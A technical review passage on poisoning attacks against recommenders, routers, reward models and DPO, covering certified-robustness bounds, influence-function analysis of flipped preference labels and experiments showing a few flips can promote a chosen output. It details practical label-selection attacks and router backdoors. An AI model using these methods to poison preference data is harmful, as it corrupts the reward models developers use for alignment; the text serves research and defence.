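Suppose a user has honestly rated products 1 to 10 and the rule has to predict the rating for product 11. Three equally large groups of profiles match all ten ratings: honest profiles that rate product 11, fake copies of those profiles, and fake copies of honest profiles that skipped it. The third group fills the gap with the reverse of the correct rating, so the prediction is 2/3 when it should be 1. The error does not recur at product 12, because by then the user has rated product 11 and the profiles with the reversed rating no longer match.

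The error is therefore 1/3 on every odd product and zero on every even one, which gives a root-mean-square distortion of

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac19}=\frac{1}{3\sqrt2}\approx0.24$$

This figure is the same after 10 ratings as after 1,000, because each further pair that the user rates eliminates half of the remaining fake profiles and half of the remaining honest ones. The eliminated fake profiles had reversed the pair. The eliminated honest ones had left it blank, so they score lower than a fake profile that matches the user's rating. For a linear algorithm facing the same share of fake profiles, the bound drops below 0.24 at the seventh rating.

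A linear algorithm that had learned the honest users' shared taste would handle this case well. Taken together, the fake profiles are equivalent to a coin toss on every pair, so each pair that the user rates honestly halves the odds that the user is fake. The prediction for the next odd product starts at 0.75 and rises to 0.83 after one pair, 0.9 after two and more than 0.999 after ten. Yan and Van Roy concede that a different nearest-neighbour rule might also handle their example, but object that it would be difficult to know whether such a rule behaves well in every situation.

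### The test on Netflix ratings

Yan and Van Roy then compared three algorithms on public Netflix ratings. They sampled 5,000 users and 500 films, using 4,000 users as honest training data and keeping 1,000 for testing. They added 444, 1,714 or 4,000 fake profiles, making up 10%, 30% or 50% of the enlarged training set. The fake profiles had top ratings for 250 of the films, ratings drawn from each film's real distribution for the others, and as many blanks as the honest profiles.

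The first algorithm averaged the ten nearest neighbours, the second, naive Bayes, fitted a set of taste groups to the data, and the third was kernel density estimation, a linear algorithm. For test users with long histories, fake profiles moved the predictions of naive Bayes and the kernel method much less than those of nearest neighbours. Distortion for both methods stayed under the theoretical limit throughout. At 40 ratings, that limit is 0.036, 0.067 and 0.093 for the three shares of fake profiles, on a scale where one star is 0.25. Nearest neighbours far exceeded the limit, although its distortion also fell as users rated more films. With short histories, naive Bayes and nearest neighbours both moved more than the kernel method, which makes more cautious predictions when stored profiles have missing ratings.

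The more robust algorithms were no less accurate. On honest data and long histories, naive Bayes had the lowest prediction error and nearest neighbours the highest, though none was competitive with Netflix's own system. The attack is less convincing, because it promoted half the catalogue. That suits a measure that averages over films, but a seller would usually promote one product. Like the DePaul experiments, the test did not include an attack computed against a fitted model.

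### The robust kernel method also stores every profile

These results may look like a victory for fitted models over stored judgements, but the kernel method in the Netflix test keeps every profile and consults all of them for each prediction:

$$\hat s(x)=\frac{\sum_w m(w,x)\,s_w}{\sum_w m(w,x)}$$

Here w runs over the stored profiles, s_w is w's rating of the film, smoothed, and m(w, x) measures how well w matches the user's history x. The match is a product with one factor for each film the user has rated. With Yan and Van Roy's settings, a difference of one star on a film multiplies the weight by roughly 0.19, so a profile that is one star off on five films counts about 1/4,000 as much as one that agrees on all five. The nearest-neighbour rule instead uses only ten profiles, and a fake profile among the ten can count nearly as much as any honest one.

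Yan and Van Roy also prove that every linear algorithm is a kernel method in a general sense, and that every such kernel method is linear. Each stored profile contributes its own distribution, and the algorithm averages these distributions. The exact bound therefore applies to a form of memory-based aggregation and does not separate stored judgements from learned ones. Robustness depends on whether evidence from the user's history can keep reducing the weight of misleading profiles.

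For fitted models such as naive Bayes, the guarantee is weaker. Yan and Van Roy call such a model asymptotically linear if its learned distribution approaches the weighted mix as the data grows. With enough data, the same bound then holds approximately and with high probability. This weaker guarantee assumes that the honest and the fake profiles are independent draws from two fixed distributions, and for naive Bayes the proof also requires the blanks to occur at random. An attacker who computes each fake profile from the honest data violates the first assumption. Under certain conditions, pLSA and PCA are also asymptotically linear, which is consistent with their good results against the DePaul group's average attack.

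### Votes that a few false labels cannot overturn

A system can also use stored cases as voters and predict the label that most of the k nearest cases carry. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, proved how many false examples such a vote tolerates. Let s_a be the number of votes for the winning label and s_b the number for the runner-up. If ties count against the winner, the prediction stays the same as long as the attacker changes, adds or removes no more than

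$$e^*=\left\lceil\frac{s_a-s_b}{2}\right\rceil-1$$

examples. At worst, a false example turns one vote for the winner into a vote for the runner-up, which shortens the lead by two. Injecting a new example can do the same damage, because it may push an honest neighbour out of the k.

If nine of 11 neighbours are labelled "good" and two "bad", the lead is seven, so e* is 3. Changing three labels leaves the vote at 6 to 5, and changing a fourth reverses it. Preference labels seldom produce such a clear majority. If the neighbours agreed at the rate of InstructGPT's contractors, roughly 73%, the vote would be 8 to 3 and would tolerate only two changes. With 101 neighbours and the same agreement rate, the vote would be 73 to 28 and would tolerate 22.

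Adding honest cases elsewhere in the store does not raise the number of false cases an attacker needs. In a store of 100,000 cases, an attacker could reverse that 73-to-28 vote with 23 well-placed false ones, or 0.023% of the data. *Robust Nonparametric Regression under Poisoning Attack* (2023), which studies methods that estimate a value from nearby examples, likewise concludes that an attacker does best by concentrating on a small region. Sparse ratings like those in the DePaul experiments weaken the protection further, because the fake accounts have no honest majority to overcome.

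A developer can get the same kind of guarantee from fitted models by training many of them. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training data into separate parts, trained one neural network on each and combined their predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on that example's content, so inserting one example can affect only one network's vote. If 36 of 51 networks predict one label and the other 15 predict another, ten insertions cannot change the result. Altering an existing example can change two votes, because the altered version may be assigned to a different part, which changes the training data of two networks.

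On MNIST, which has 60,000 handwritten digits for training, Levine and Feizi guaranteed the correct prediction for at least half the test images against more than 500 insertions or deletions. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, the guarantee covered only nine. If attackers can only flip labels, each network can learn from all the images without their labels and use labels only from its own part of the data. With this version, the guarantee rose to over 600 flips on MNIST, or 1% of the labels, and over 300 on CIFAR-10. It suits preference data in one respect, since an annotator who flips labels usually cannot change the texts.

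Partitioning leaves each network few labels to train on. When Jia and colleagues compared the methods on MNIST, they used 2,500 parts, which leaves 24 images for each network. Split the same way, InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts would come to 13 per part. With 50 parts, each reward model would have 660 prompts, but even a unanimous vote would tolerate at most 25 inserted comparisons. A better design may not be much more robust, because partition ensembles come within a constant factor of the best possible robustness if the *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) holds and each model learns from its data as efficiently as possible.

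Jia and colleagues found that votes among stored examples gave stronger guarantees than partition ensembles. Their best results came from letting every stored example within a fixed distance vote. With 1,000 poisoned examples on MNIST, the accuracy they could guarantee was 40.8% higher than for Levine and Feizi's method. One reason is that each poisoned example corrupts only one vote. But the guarantees for ordinary nearest neighbours relied on 5,000 voters, and Jia and colleagues found that using more voters lowers accuracy when there is no attack. The guarantees also depend on how similarity is measured. Replacing simple image features with those of CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images, raised the guaranteed accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 43% at 500 poisoned examples, assuming that nobody had poisoned CLIP.

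The fixed-distance version also allows a proof that limits how many predictions a set of false examples can change. An attacker may have enough false examples to reverse either of two predictions but not both. Jia and colleagues used this to certify groups of predictions together, which added 15.1% to the guaranteed accuracy on MNIST at 1,000 poisoned examples. Their method requires every prediction in a group to have a different label. Digits have ten labels, but a preference has only two, so a group could contain at most two predictions and the gain would probably be small.

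### Conditions for carrying the results over to reward models

Yan and Van Roy's bound shrinks because the person receiving the recommendations keeps providing evidence of their own taste. A standard reward model, as described in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), receives only the query and the response, so a later user's history can't reduce the influence of false comparisons that distort a score.

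Without a history, a linear algorithm relies on the honest share of the data for protection. If every annotator judged every pair of answers and 10% of the annotators were dishonest, they could shift the pooled probability of preferring one answer by at most ten percentage points. Collecting more data in the same proportions would not reduce this. Preference datasets have far less coverage, so an attacker who supplies 10% of all labels can supply most of the labels on a chosen topic. A developer might use comparisons labelled by trusted staff in place of the missing history, and give less weight to data that predicts those labels badly. False labels on a subject outside the trusted set would still go undetected, like the fake profiles in the film example, which matched the user on everything except the target.

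A neural reward model is also not linear. Training it on honest and false comparisons together does not produce a weighted mix of the models that each set would have produced alone, because both sets adjust the same parameters. The asymptotic version of the theorem might apply to some reward models, but it assumes the fake data is drawn at random, which excludes the attacks that matter most.

Even a valid bound on average error would offer limited protection, because policy training favours the outputs with the highest scores. Suppose that false labels raise the score of one output in 1,000 by 1 point on a scale from 0 to 1 and leave the others correct. The root-mean-square error is only 0.03, yet the policy may learn to produce that output. Certified votes have a similar weakness, because each certificate covers the prediction for one input, while a policy can move towards any output whose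 neighbours include enough false cases.

No published experiment appears to put a nearest-neighbour reward estimator and a fitted reward model through the same poisoning attack. The closest relatives of such an estimator are routers, programs that decide whether to send a user's query to a strong, expensive language model or a weaker, cheaper one. *RouteLLM* (2024) describes a router that stores comparisons between models and fits a new Bradley-Terry model for every incoming query q. It weights each stored query q_i by

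$$\omega_i=\gamma^{\,1+S(q,q_i)}$$

where S is a scaled measure of similarity and γ a constant. With only two models to compare, the fitted probability is simply the weighted share of stored comparisons that the strong model won. If γ were 10, the most similar query possible would have a weight of 100 and one with zero similarity a weight of 10. Ten near-identical queries among 1,000 unrelated ones would then carry only 9% of the total weight. A false label in this store would affect the decision on every query, if only slightly, so storing judgements does not automatically keep their effects local.

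One router in *Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation for Efficient LLM Routing* (2025) finds the single closest stored query and chooses whichever model won there. A false label therefore decides the choice of model for every query whose closest stored query carries that label, and affects no others. The vote certificate is zero. *Doing More with Less* (2025), a survey of routing methods, describes a compromise that rates each model on all comparisons, rates it again on the nearest ones, and combines the two ratings, so a false label has a small effect on all queries and a larger effect on nearby ones.

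*Life-Cycle Routing Vulnerabilities of LLM Router* (2025) compared several kinds of router under backdoor attacks, in which poisoned training data plants a trigger. Routers built on neural networks tended to be the least robust, and those that need no training were the most robust. *RerouteGuard* (2026) counts RouteLLM's similarity-weighted method as training-free. The 2025 paper attributes the weakness of neural routers largely to how well they extract features from the data. That is plausible, since a network can learn a trigger phrase as a feature, while adding the phrase to a query may barely change which stored queries are most similar. The finding is only indirect evidence about reward models, because a router chooses a model before there is any answer to score, and no policy trains against its decisions.

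## Theory of how one comparison moves a reward model

Yan and Van Roy's bound gives no guarantee for neural reward models, because they do not mix honest and false comparisons in fixed proportions. A short calculation gives the effect of a false label on a simpler, linear reward model, which scores an output by adding up weighted features. The main theoretical results on how hard it is to poison preference data are for this linear model or its DPO equivalent.

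### The effect of one flipped label

A linear reward model computes r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y). Here φ(x, y) is a fixed list of numbers that describe the output, such as its length and politeness, and θ is the list of weights that training fits. For each comparison, let z be the winner's features minus the loser's. The score gap is then θ·z, and the comparison adds log(1 + e^(−θ·z)) to the loss. Flipping the label reverses the sign of z, so the loss rises by

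$$\log(1+e^{\theta\cdot z})-\log(1+e^{-\theta\cdot z})=\theta\cdot z$$

This identity is exact for every θ. The term that a flip adds to the loss has gradient z, so the flip pushes the weights against z equally strongly whatever their current values. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* proves this for a version of DPO and gives the same identity for linear reward models.

The other comparisons resist the push. Near the weights that fit the honest labels best, the loss (summed over comparisons) is shaped like a bowl, and the Hessian H, the matrix of its second derivatives, measures how steep the sides are:

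$$H=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,z_i z_i^{\top}$$

where p_i is the probability that the model gives to label i. The weights settle where the pull of the bowl balances the push of the flip. That gives the change in the weights, and from it the change in the score gap of any other pair with feature difference z′:

$$\Delta\theta\approx -H^{-1}z,\qquad \Delta(\theta\cdot z')\approx -z'^{\top}H^{-1}z$$

This is an influence function, the kind of estimate that Fang and colleagues used to choose which real users to target. It describes how a false label on one pair affects the model's comparison of another. The flip affects the second pair if the two responses in that pair differ in features whose weights the flip has moved, even if the pair is about a different subject and looks nothing like the flipped one. The effect grows with the size of z′ and shrinks as more honest comparisons bear on the same features,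 because they make the loss rise more steeply around its minimum.

### A worked example with sixty labels against forty

Suppose 100 comparisons differ only in length, always by one unit, and annotators preferred the longer answer in 60 of them. The model has one weight, θ, and its best fit is ln(60/40) = 0.405, which reproduces the 60% preference. If an attacker flips one of the 60 labels, the count becomes 59 to 41 and the weight falls to ln(59/41) = 0.364. The formula gives nearly the same result, since H is 100 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 24 and the weight should therefore fall by 1/24, or 0.042.

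Every pair of answers that differ in length now has a different score gap, whatever the answers are about. For a pair that differs by one unit, the predicted preference for the longer answer drops from 60% to 59%. For a pair that differs by five units it drops from 88.4% to 86.1%, so the false label does more to a comparison that nobody made than to the one it was attached to. Ten flips produce a tie. Eleven make the weight ln(49/51) = −0.040, and the model then prefers the shorter answer everywhere. (Multiplying the single-flip estimate by eleven would give −0.053, so the approximation gets worse as the flips add up.)

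Now suppose the comparisons cover 20 topics, with five on each, and a nearest-neighbour system with k = 5 predicts from the five comparisons on the query's topic. One flip changes its prediction by 0.2 on one topic and has no effect on the other 19. If queries are spread evenly over the topics, the average change is 0.2/20 = 0.01, the same as the one-point drop in the linear model. In this example, the two methods differ only in how they distribute the change across queries.

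How opinion is distributed across topics matters when flips can change a majority. If annotators favour longer answers three to two on every topic, each flip can reverse one topic in the store, so eleven flips can reverse eleven of the 20. The linear model scores longer answers higher after nine flips, scores both lengths equally after ten, and scores shorter answers higher on every topic after eleven. If instead annotators unanimously favour longer answers on 12 topics and shorter ones on the other eight, the total is still 60 to 40, but reversing a topic in the store takes three flips, so eleven flips can reverse only three topics. The linear model still reverses on every topic at the eleventh flip, though it was already wrong about eight topics before the attack.

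An attacker with very few labels can therefore change a store's preferences wherever the honest margin is small, either because there are few honest labels or because they are closely divided. Certified votes measure exactly this local margin. A linear model with a shared feature pools the evidence from all these places, which makes each one harder to change, but an attacker who can overturn the pooled majority changes them all at once.

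Pooling helps only if many comparisons involve the feature. Suppose only five comparisons in a large dataset differ in whether the answer mentions a certain drug, and three of the five favour mentioning it. One flip then moves the weight on mentioning it from ln(3/2) = 0.405 to ln(2/3) = −0.405. The other comparisons don't reduce this shift, because they add nothing to H in that direction. The sparse Yelp data in Fang and colleagues' experiments had a similar weakness.

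### When a false label stays local

The spread is zero when z′ᵀH⁻¹z is zero. In the extreme case, every comparison has its own feature, and flipping a label changes only that feature's weight. Such a model is a lookup table and can't score anything new. A reward model needs overlapping features to generalise from honest labels, but the same overlap spreads the effect of false labels to other inputs.

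Two pairs may have no feature in common and still affect each other through other comparisons. Suppose that 48 comparisons differ only in length, 48 only in politeness, and 48 in both, where the longer answer is also the more polite one. If opinion is close to evenly divided, then

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}24&12\\12&24\end{pmatrix}$$

Flipping a label that favoured a longer answer lowers the weight on length by 0.056 and raises the weight on politeness by 0.028. The weight on politeness rises because the labels on the mixed comparisons have not changed, so politeness must account for more of those preferences when length accounts for less. A flip leaves a feature's weight unchanged only if no chain of comparisons connects that feature to the features in the flipped pair.

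### Why neural networks escape the formula

In a neural reward model, flipping a label still adds exactly the score gap r(winner) − r(loser) to the loss. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* shows that the gradient of this gap equals the difference between the gradients of the two scores, which is no longer a fixed vector because it changes with the network's parameters. The network learns its features during training, so a flipped label can alter the features as well as the weights on them.

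The balance argument is also weaker for neural networks. A linear model's loss has a single lowest point if the comparisons cover all the features, but a network's loss can have many, and which one training reaches depends on the starting parameters and the order of the data. Wu and colleagues report that initialisation matters a great deal for attacks on neural networks, and that inverting the Hessian, H, becomes impractical as the model grows. For a reward model with 6 billion parameters, like the one Ouyang and colleagues used, H would have about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ entries. Wu and colleagues instead ran their gradient-based attack on a compressed version of the inputs, obtained from a reward model trained on clean data or from PCA.

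If the developer freezes the network and trains only its last layer, the features are fixed and the linear formula applies again. If the developer trains the whole network, the formula is at best a local estimate. Some filters use this estimate to look for bad labels, but it can't establish how far the effects of false labels spread in practice.

### The cheapest set of flips

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* starts from a reward model that the attacker wants and asks for the smallest change in labels that produces it. The analysis assumes a linear model with n fixed features and N pairs of outputs. Let t_i be the probability that annotators prefer the first output of pair i, and let z_i now be the first output's features minus the second's. At the best fit,

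$$\sum_i z_i\,t_i=\sum_i z_i\,\sigma(\theta\cdot z_i)$$

The labels affect the reward model only through the sum on the left, so two sets of labels with the same sum produce the same reward model. In the length example, it makes no difference which eleven labels the attacker flips. If some pairs differed by two units of length, flipping the label on one of them would have the same effect as two ordinary flips.

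Write Φ for the matrix with the z_i as its columns, t_O for the honest labels, and t_A for the labels under some existing attack. The cheapest equivalent attack changes the labels by the ζ that solves

$$\min_{\zeta}\ \|\zeta\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Phi\zeta=\Phi(t_A-t_O),\qquad 0\le t_O+\zeta\le 1$$

where ‖ζ‖₁ is the total amount of change. This is a linear programme, which standard software solves. It has N unknowns but only n equations, so a dataset with many more pairs than features leaves the attacker plenty of room to economise.

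The paper also bounds the minimum cost. Let d = t_A − t_O be the changes under the existing attack, and let P = Φ⁺Φ, where Φ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of Φ. P keeps the part of d that affects the reward model and discards the rest. Then

$$\frac{\|Pd\|_2^2}{\|Pd\|_\infty}\ \le\ \text{minimum cost}\ \le\ \min\big\{\|(1-\alpha)Pd+\alpha d\|_1,\ \|d\|_1\big\}$$

Here ‖·‖₂ is Euclidean length, ‖·‖_∞ is the largest entry in absolute value, and α, which lies between 0 and 1, pulls the labels back into the allowed range. If the labels never leave that range, α is zero. For the eleven flips in the length example, both bounds equal 11, so no smaller change to the labels gives the same weight.

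These results idealise the attack by assuming that the attacker knows the features and can change a label by a fraction, as if shifting the share of annotators who choose it. They also assume that the developer finds the best fit exactly. With one annotator per pair, the attacker has to round the solution to whole labels.

The paper proves that adding features never reduces the amount of manipulation needed to reach the same target reward, and suggests that models with more features are more robust. That suggestion holds only for a fixed target. A larger set of features also contains more rare ones, like the drug mention above, which a single flip may reverse.

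When the network's features can change during training, several reward models may fit the labels equally well, so the analysis relaxes the definition of success to require only that the target be one of the best fits, even though training might find another. In the worst case, the n equations reduce to one and the minimum cost can fall much further. The paper calls this bound too conservative for practical use, because suitable features may not exist and training may not find them if they do.

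In tests on random data, savings appeared once there were about five times as many pairs as features. The paper then applied the method to Wang and colleagues' attack to make answers longer, which flipped 5% of the labels in two public preference datasets. It used each language model's initial features to choose the flips, but trained the whole model with DPO. The table gives the average increase in answer length relative to a model trained on the original labels.

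| Dataset and model | Pairs per feature | Flips saved | Longer answers, original attack | Longer answers, reduced attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 18 | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 14 | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 39 | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
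| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 31 | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |

Within each dataset, savings rise with the number of pairs per feature, as the theory predicts. On a third dataset, which had fewer training pairs than features, the method saved nothing. But the savings are modest, and on HH-RLHF the attack also had a weaker effect. With 30% fewer flips, Phi-3.5-mini kept only half of its extra length. The main results do not include the original attack at the lower flip rate, so it is unclear how much of the remaining effect comes from choosing the flips well.

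### Whole labels and log-linear DPO

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* does not use fractional labels. It studies log-linear policies, which give output y a probability proportional to e^(u·ψ(x, y)), with fixed features ψ and weights u. DPO's implicit reward is then linear in ψ, with weights β(u − u_ref), where u_ref is the reference policy's weights. Flipping a label shifts the gradient of the loss by β times the feature difference between winner and loser, whatever the value of u.

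Suppose the attacker wants training to end at weights u†, where the gradient of the honest loss is g†. Training stops where the total gradient is zero, so the attacker needs a set of flips that together shift the gradient by −g†. In the length example, the honest gradient at a weight of −0.040 is −11, and each flip of a label that favoured the longer answer adds 1, so the attack takes eleven flips.

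The paper assumes that every feature vector has length at most 1. Two of them can then differ by at most 2, one flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β, and the attack needs at least

$$\frac{\|g^\dagger\|-\varepsilon}{2\beta}$$

flips, where ε is the gradient the attacker is willing to leave uncancelled. A sharper test takes account of whether the shifts point the same way. Let B be the size of the largest shift and μ the highest similarity between any two of them, from 0 for perpendicular shifts to 1 for parallel ones. No set of K flips can succeed if

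$$(\|g^\dagger\|-\varepsilon)^2> B^2\big(K+\mu K(K-1)\big)$$

With B = 1, ε = 0 and a gradient of length 11 to cancel, an attack can succeed with eleven flips if the shifts are parallel, but needs at least 121 if they are perpendicular. Shifts are parallel when the comparisons differ in the same features. The overlap that spreads a false label therefore also reduces the number of flips a broad attack needs.

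Finding the best set of flips is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Some targets cannot be reached with any set of flips. For example, if no pair in the dataset differs in a certain feature, no flip directly changes that feature's weight.

The paper offers two search methods. One treats the choice of flips as a lattice problem, a type of problem common in cryptography, and aims for the fewest flips. The other picks flips greedily, one at a time. In tests, each method had to recover a secret set of flips from the gradient they would cancel, using feature differences that a small frozen language model computed from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. With seven flips among 50 pairs, both methods recovered all seven. The greedy method took about 0.0001 seconds and the lattice method 0.7 seconds. With ten flips among 401 pairs, the greedy method did better when the pairs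 were chosen to have dissimilar shifts, because this made the secret flips easier to distinguish from the others.

Planting the answer guarantees that a solution exists, so these experiments test the search and do not show how many flips it would take to make a policy harmful. Even when the lattice method picked the wrong flips, the retrained policy was about as close to the intended one as when it picked the right flips. The paper attributes this to the small training sets.

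### Adding comparisons to enforce a policy

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who can add comparisons to the honest data but cannot change it. The attacker knows the full training set-up and can write a pair of outputs with any feature difference. They aim to bring the trained policy within a set distance of a target policy, using as few added comparisons as possible.

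In the length example, an attacker who adds comparisons with a one-unit difference needs 21 of them to turn 60–40 into 60–61. Flipping took only eleven labels, because each flip also removes an honest vote. But an attacker who can choose the answers freely can bring the weight to about −0.040, as eleven flips did, by adding two comparisons that each favour an answer 16 units shorter than the other.

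The general results use the same idea, with the attacker adding identical copies of one well-chosen comparison. A larger feature difference increases the pull of each copy, but only up to a point, because a label that the model already predicts confidently has little pull. If s is the score gap that the target reward gives the added pair, the useful pull is s/(1 + e^s), which peaks at about 0.278 when s is about 1.28. The constant 0.278 appears in all the bounds below.

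Let N be the number of honest comparisons, θ† the weights of a reward that makes the target policy the best one, and λ the strength of a penalty that keeps the fitted weights small. For single-turn answers and a standard reward model followed by policy training, Nika and colleagues prove that the attacker needs no more than

$$m_{\text{RM}}\le\left\lceil\frac{\lambda\|\theta^\dagger\|^2+2N\|\theta^\dagger\|}{0.278}\right\rceil$$

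added comparisons. If policy training has no penalty for leaving the reference policy, a similar limit holds that also grows with N and with the number of possible prompts and answers. For log-linear DPO they prove an upper limit that likewise grows with N, and a lower one:

$$m_{\text{DPO}}\ge 2\left\lceil\frac{\lambda\big(\|u^\dagger-u_{\text{ref}}\|-\sqrt{\varepsilon'}\big)^2}{2\times 0.278}\right\rceil-N$$

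where ε′ is the allowed error in the weights. They conclude that the further the target lies from the reference policy, the more DPO resists the attack relative to reward-model training. The work is purely theoretical, and this conclusion has a narrow basis. With λ = 1, a target at distance 10 and no allowed error, the lower limit falls to zero once there are 360 honest comparisons. With λ = 0, as in the DPO loss that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, it gives no protection at all.

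DPO's advantage also depends on where the penalty applies. If the reward model and the policy use the same features, θ† equals β(u† − u_ref). With no honest data and negligible error, an attack on DPO then needs about 1/β² times as many added comparisons as one on the reward model. At β = 0.1 this is 100 times as many, because the same λ penalises weights that are ten times larger under DPO. A developer could make the reward model equally resistant in this setting by raising λ.

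### Why the costs differ

The two analyses of label flipping solve the same equation when the loss has no extra penalty. The gradient g† that the flips must cancel is the difference between the label sums under the target and under the honest labels. One analysis quickly finds the solution with the least total flipping because it allows fractional labels. If every pair differs by two units and the target requires a total shift of three, it gives one and a half flips, but no set of whole flips reaches the target exactly.

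An attacker can need more added comparisons than flipped ones, or far fewer, depending on how unusual the added pairs may be. A developer who generates every pair of answers in-house prevents the attacker from using the 16-unit difference. Nika and colleagues' bounds that grow with N are upper bounds, which show how many additions are enough but do not rule out a smaller attack. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* nevertheless cites their work as showing that an attacker needs to add comparisons in proportion to the size of the honest dataset.

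All three papers also analyze how much manipulation it takes to reach a complete target, either a whole reward function or a whole policy. An attacker who wants to promote one output only needs a few score gaps to have the right sign. The influence formula suggests that the attacker can reverse a gap θ·z′ by flipping the labels with the largest z′ᵀH⁻¹z until their combined effect exceeds the gap. For the drug that appears in only five comparisons, one flip is enough, however large the rest of the dataset is.

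## Experiments that flip labels in reward-model training data

The influence formula for linear reward models suggests that a few flipped labels can reverse an output's ranking if little of the unmanipulated data concerns that output. Wu and colleagues tested this on trained reward models, most of them neural networks. In their language-model test, flipping 0.3% of the labels raised the lowest-scoring answer to the top. Wang and colleagues tried to change the length of answers in general and had to flip at least 3%. Both groups worked mainly with LLaMA-7B, a language model from early 2023. Experiments on newer models have usually also changed the attacker's goal or the training method, so they show only roughly whether the early figures still hold.

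### Two ways to choose the labels

Wu and colleagues' promotion attacks tried to raise the score of the output that a reward model trained on unaltered labels scored lowest, and their demotion attacks tried to lower the score of the output it scored highest. These are the hardest targets in each dataset. Success is measured relative to the other outputs, so a promotion rate of 50% means that the target rose from the bottom to the middle, not that the attack works half the time.

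Their first family of attacks uses gradients. The number of outputs that the target beats changes in jumps, which gives a gradient method nothing to follow, so the attacker maximises the target's average lead instead:

$$U=r(c)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i r(x_i)$$

Here c is the target and the x_i are N outputs from the dataset. The attacker calculates how much a small change in each label would raise U, and flips the labels with the largest effect. For a linear reward model, the influence formula gives the effect of flipping a comparison with winner w and loser l:

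$$\Delta U\approx\big(\phi(c)-\bar\phi\big)^{\top}H^{-1}\big(\phi(l)-\phi(w)\big)$$

where φ̄ is the average of the outputs' features. Since the attacker does not know a neural network's random starting point, Wu and colleagues repeated the calculation from several and averaged the results. A version that relied on a single pretrained network had almost no success in the robot tests.

The second family of attacks needs no gradients. The attacker flips the comparisons whose losing output most resembles the target, or whose winning output does if the goal is to demote the target. Wu and colleagues measured resemblance in three ways: the distance between the raw inputs, the distance between a trained model's internal representations of them, and the difference between the scores they get from a reward model trained on unmanipulated data.

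This simple ranking works because flipping the label on a near-copy of the target almost always helps the attacker. In the formula, if the loser is an exact copy of the target and the winner is an average output, φ(l) − φ(w) equals φ(c) − φ̄, and ΔU is positive whatever the features are.

The ranking can still miss better comparisons to flip, because it ignores how much honest data covers each feature. Suppose H is diagonal, with entries of 100 for length and 1 for politeness, and the target is one unit above average on both features. If a copy of the target lost a comparison to an average output, flipping that comparison would raise U by 1/100 + 1, or 1.01. If the loser instead had average length and was two units above average in politeness, the flip would raise U by 2. The gradient method would pick the second comparison, although its loser is less similar to the target.

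### Results in four domains

Wu and colleagues flipped labels in data on the safety of chatbot answers, the movements of simulated robots (in MuJoCo), Atari games and Amazon product reviews. The chatbot data was PKU-SafeRLHF-30k, a public set of answers that annotators had compared for harmfulness. In the robot tests, the simulator's score determined which of two short recordings was preferred. The Amazon comparisons came from customers' ratings of home and kitchen products, and the reward model's input was a numerical representation of each review. The table gives the best promotion attack in each case.

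| Domain | Comparisons | Success rate of promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot safety, LLaMA-7B | About 30,000 | 100% with 0.3% of labels flipped |
| Robots: Hopper | 1,250 | Over 60% with 5%, about 90% with 10% |
| Robots: Reacher and Walker2D | 1,250 each | Just over 50% with 10% |
| Atari games | – | Nearly 50% with 5% |
| Amazon, neural network | 4,500 | 60–70% with 1%, 100% with 5% |
| Amazon, linear model | 4,500 | 100% with 10% |

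The chatbot figure comes from a single run, because training the language model was expensive. The others are averages over five runs. In the chatbot test, demotion also reached 100% success with 0.3% of labels flipped. In the robot tests, demotion was somewhat easier than promotion, and in Hopper it came close to 100% with 1% of labels flipped, or about 12 flips. Success fell slowly as the attacker saw less of the data, and in the robot tests an attacker who did not know the network's architecture did about as well as one who did. None of the defences that Wu and colleagues tried worked consistently.

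The gradient method did best at promotion in all three robot tests, but the simple ranking method did about as well when 5% of labels or fewer were flipped. In the Atari games, the two were close for promotion, and the ranking method usually won at demotion. The ranking method was also clearly better against the neural network on Amazon data. Wu and colleagues point out that their gradient attacks are approximations too. The attacks treat labels as fractional values and then round them, and they rely on compressed inputs for images and text. One attempt to avoid the compression took about 12 hours for a single Atari attack and performed poorly.

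The gradient method did slightly better against the linear model, as expected, because the influence formula fits linear models best. The ranking method is probably the bigger concern in a real attack, because its simplest version requires only the outputs. A hired annotator could carry it out by eye, voting for anything that resembles the answer they want to promote.

The best measure of resemblance varied across games and datasets. Distance between raw images was the worst of the three measures in *Breakout* and the best in *Qbert*. As in the recommender experiments, testing with a single attack is therefore not enough.

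### Why 0.3% was enough

Wu and colleagues attribute the chatbot result to repetition in the dataset. The dataset covers a limited set of prompts and answers, so many comparisons involve identical or nearly identical answers. An attacker can promote one answer by flipping the labels on any sizeable group of its copies.

In this dataset, 0.3% is about 90 labels. If those 90 include most of the comparisons that involve the target or its copies, the attacker has replaced most of the evidence about that answer, and the other 29,900 comparisons do little to keep its score low. The 0.3% figure therefore depends on how many comparisons involve the target and would not apply to a dataset with a different amount of repetition.

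The same narrowness explains why test accuracy barely moved. If 0.3% of the held-out comparisons also involve the target, and the poisoned model gets all of them wrong, its accuracy falls by at most 0.3 percentage points. Even without poisoning, reward models trained on this kind of data agree with only about 70% of held-out safety labels, so nobody would notice the change. Larger budgets in the other domains also had little effect on accuracy, particularly budgets of up to 5%.

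An attacker optimises against outputs in the dataset, but the reward model will have to score new ones. Wu and colleagues prove that an attack computed on a large enough sample is nearly as good against unseen outputs from the same source. The sample they require is

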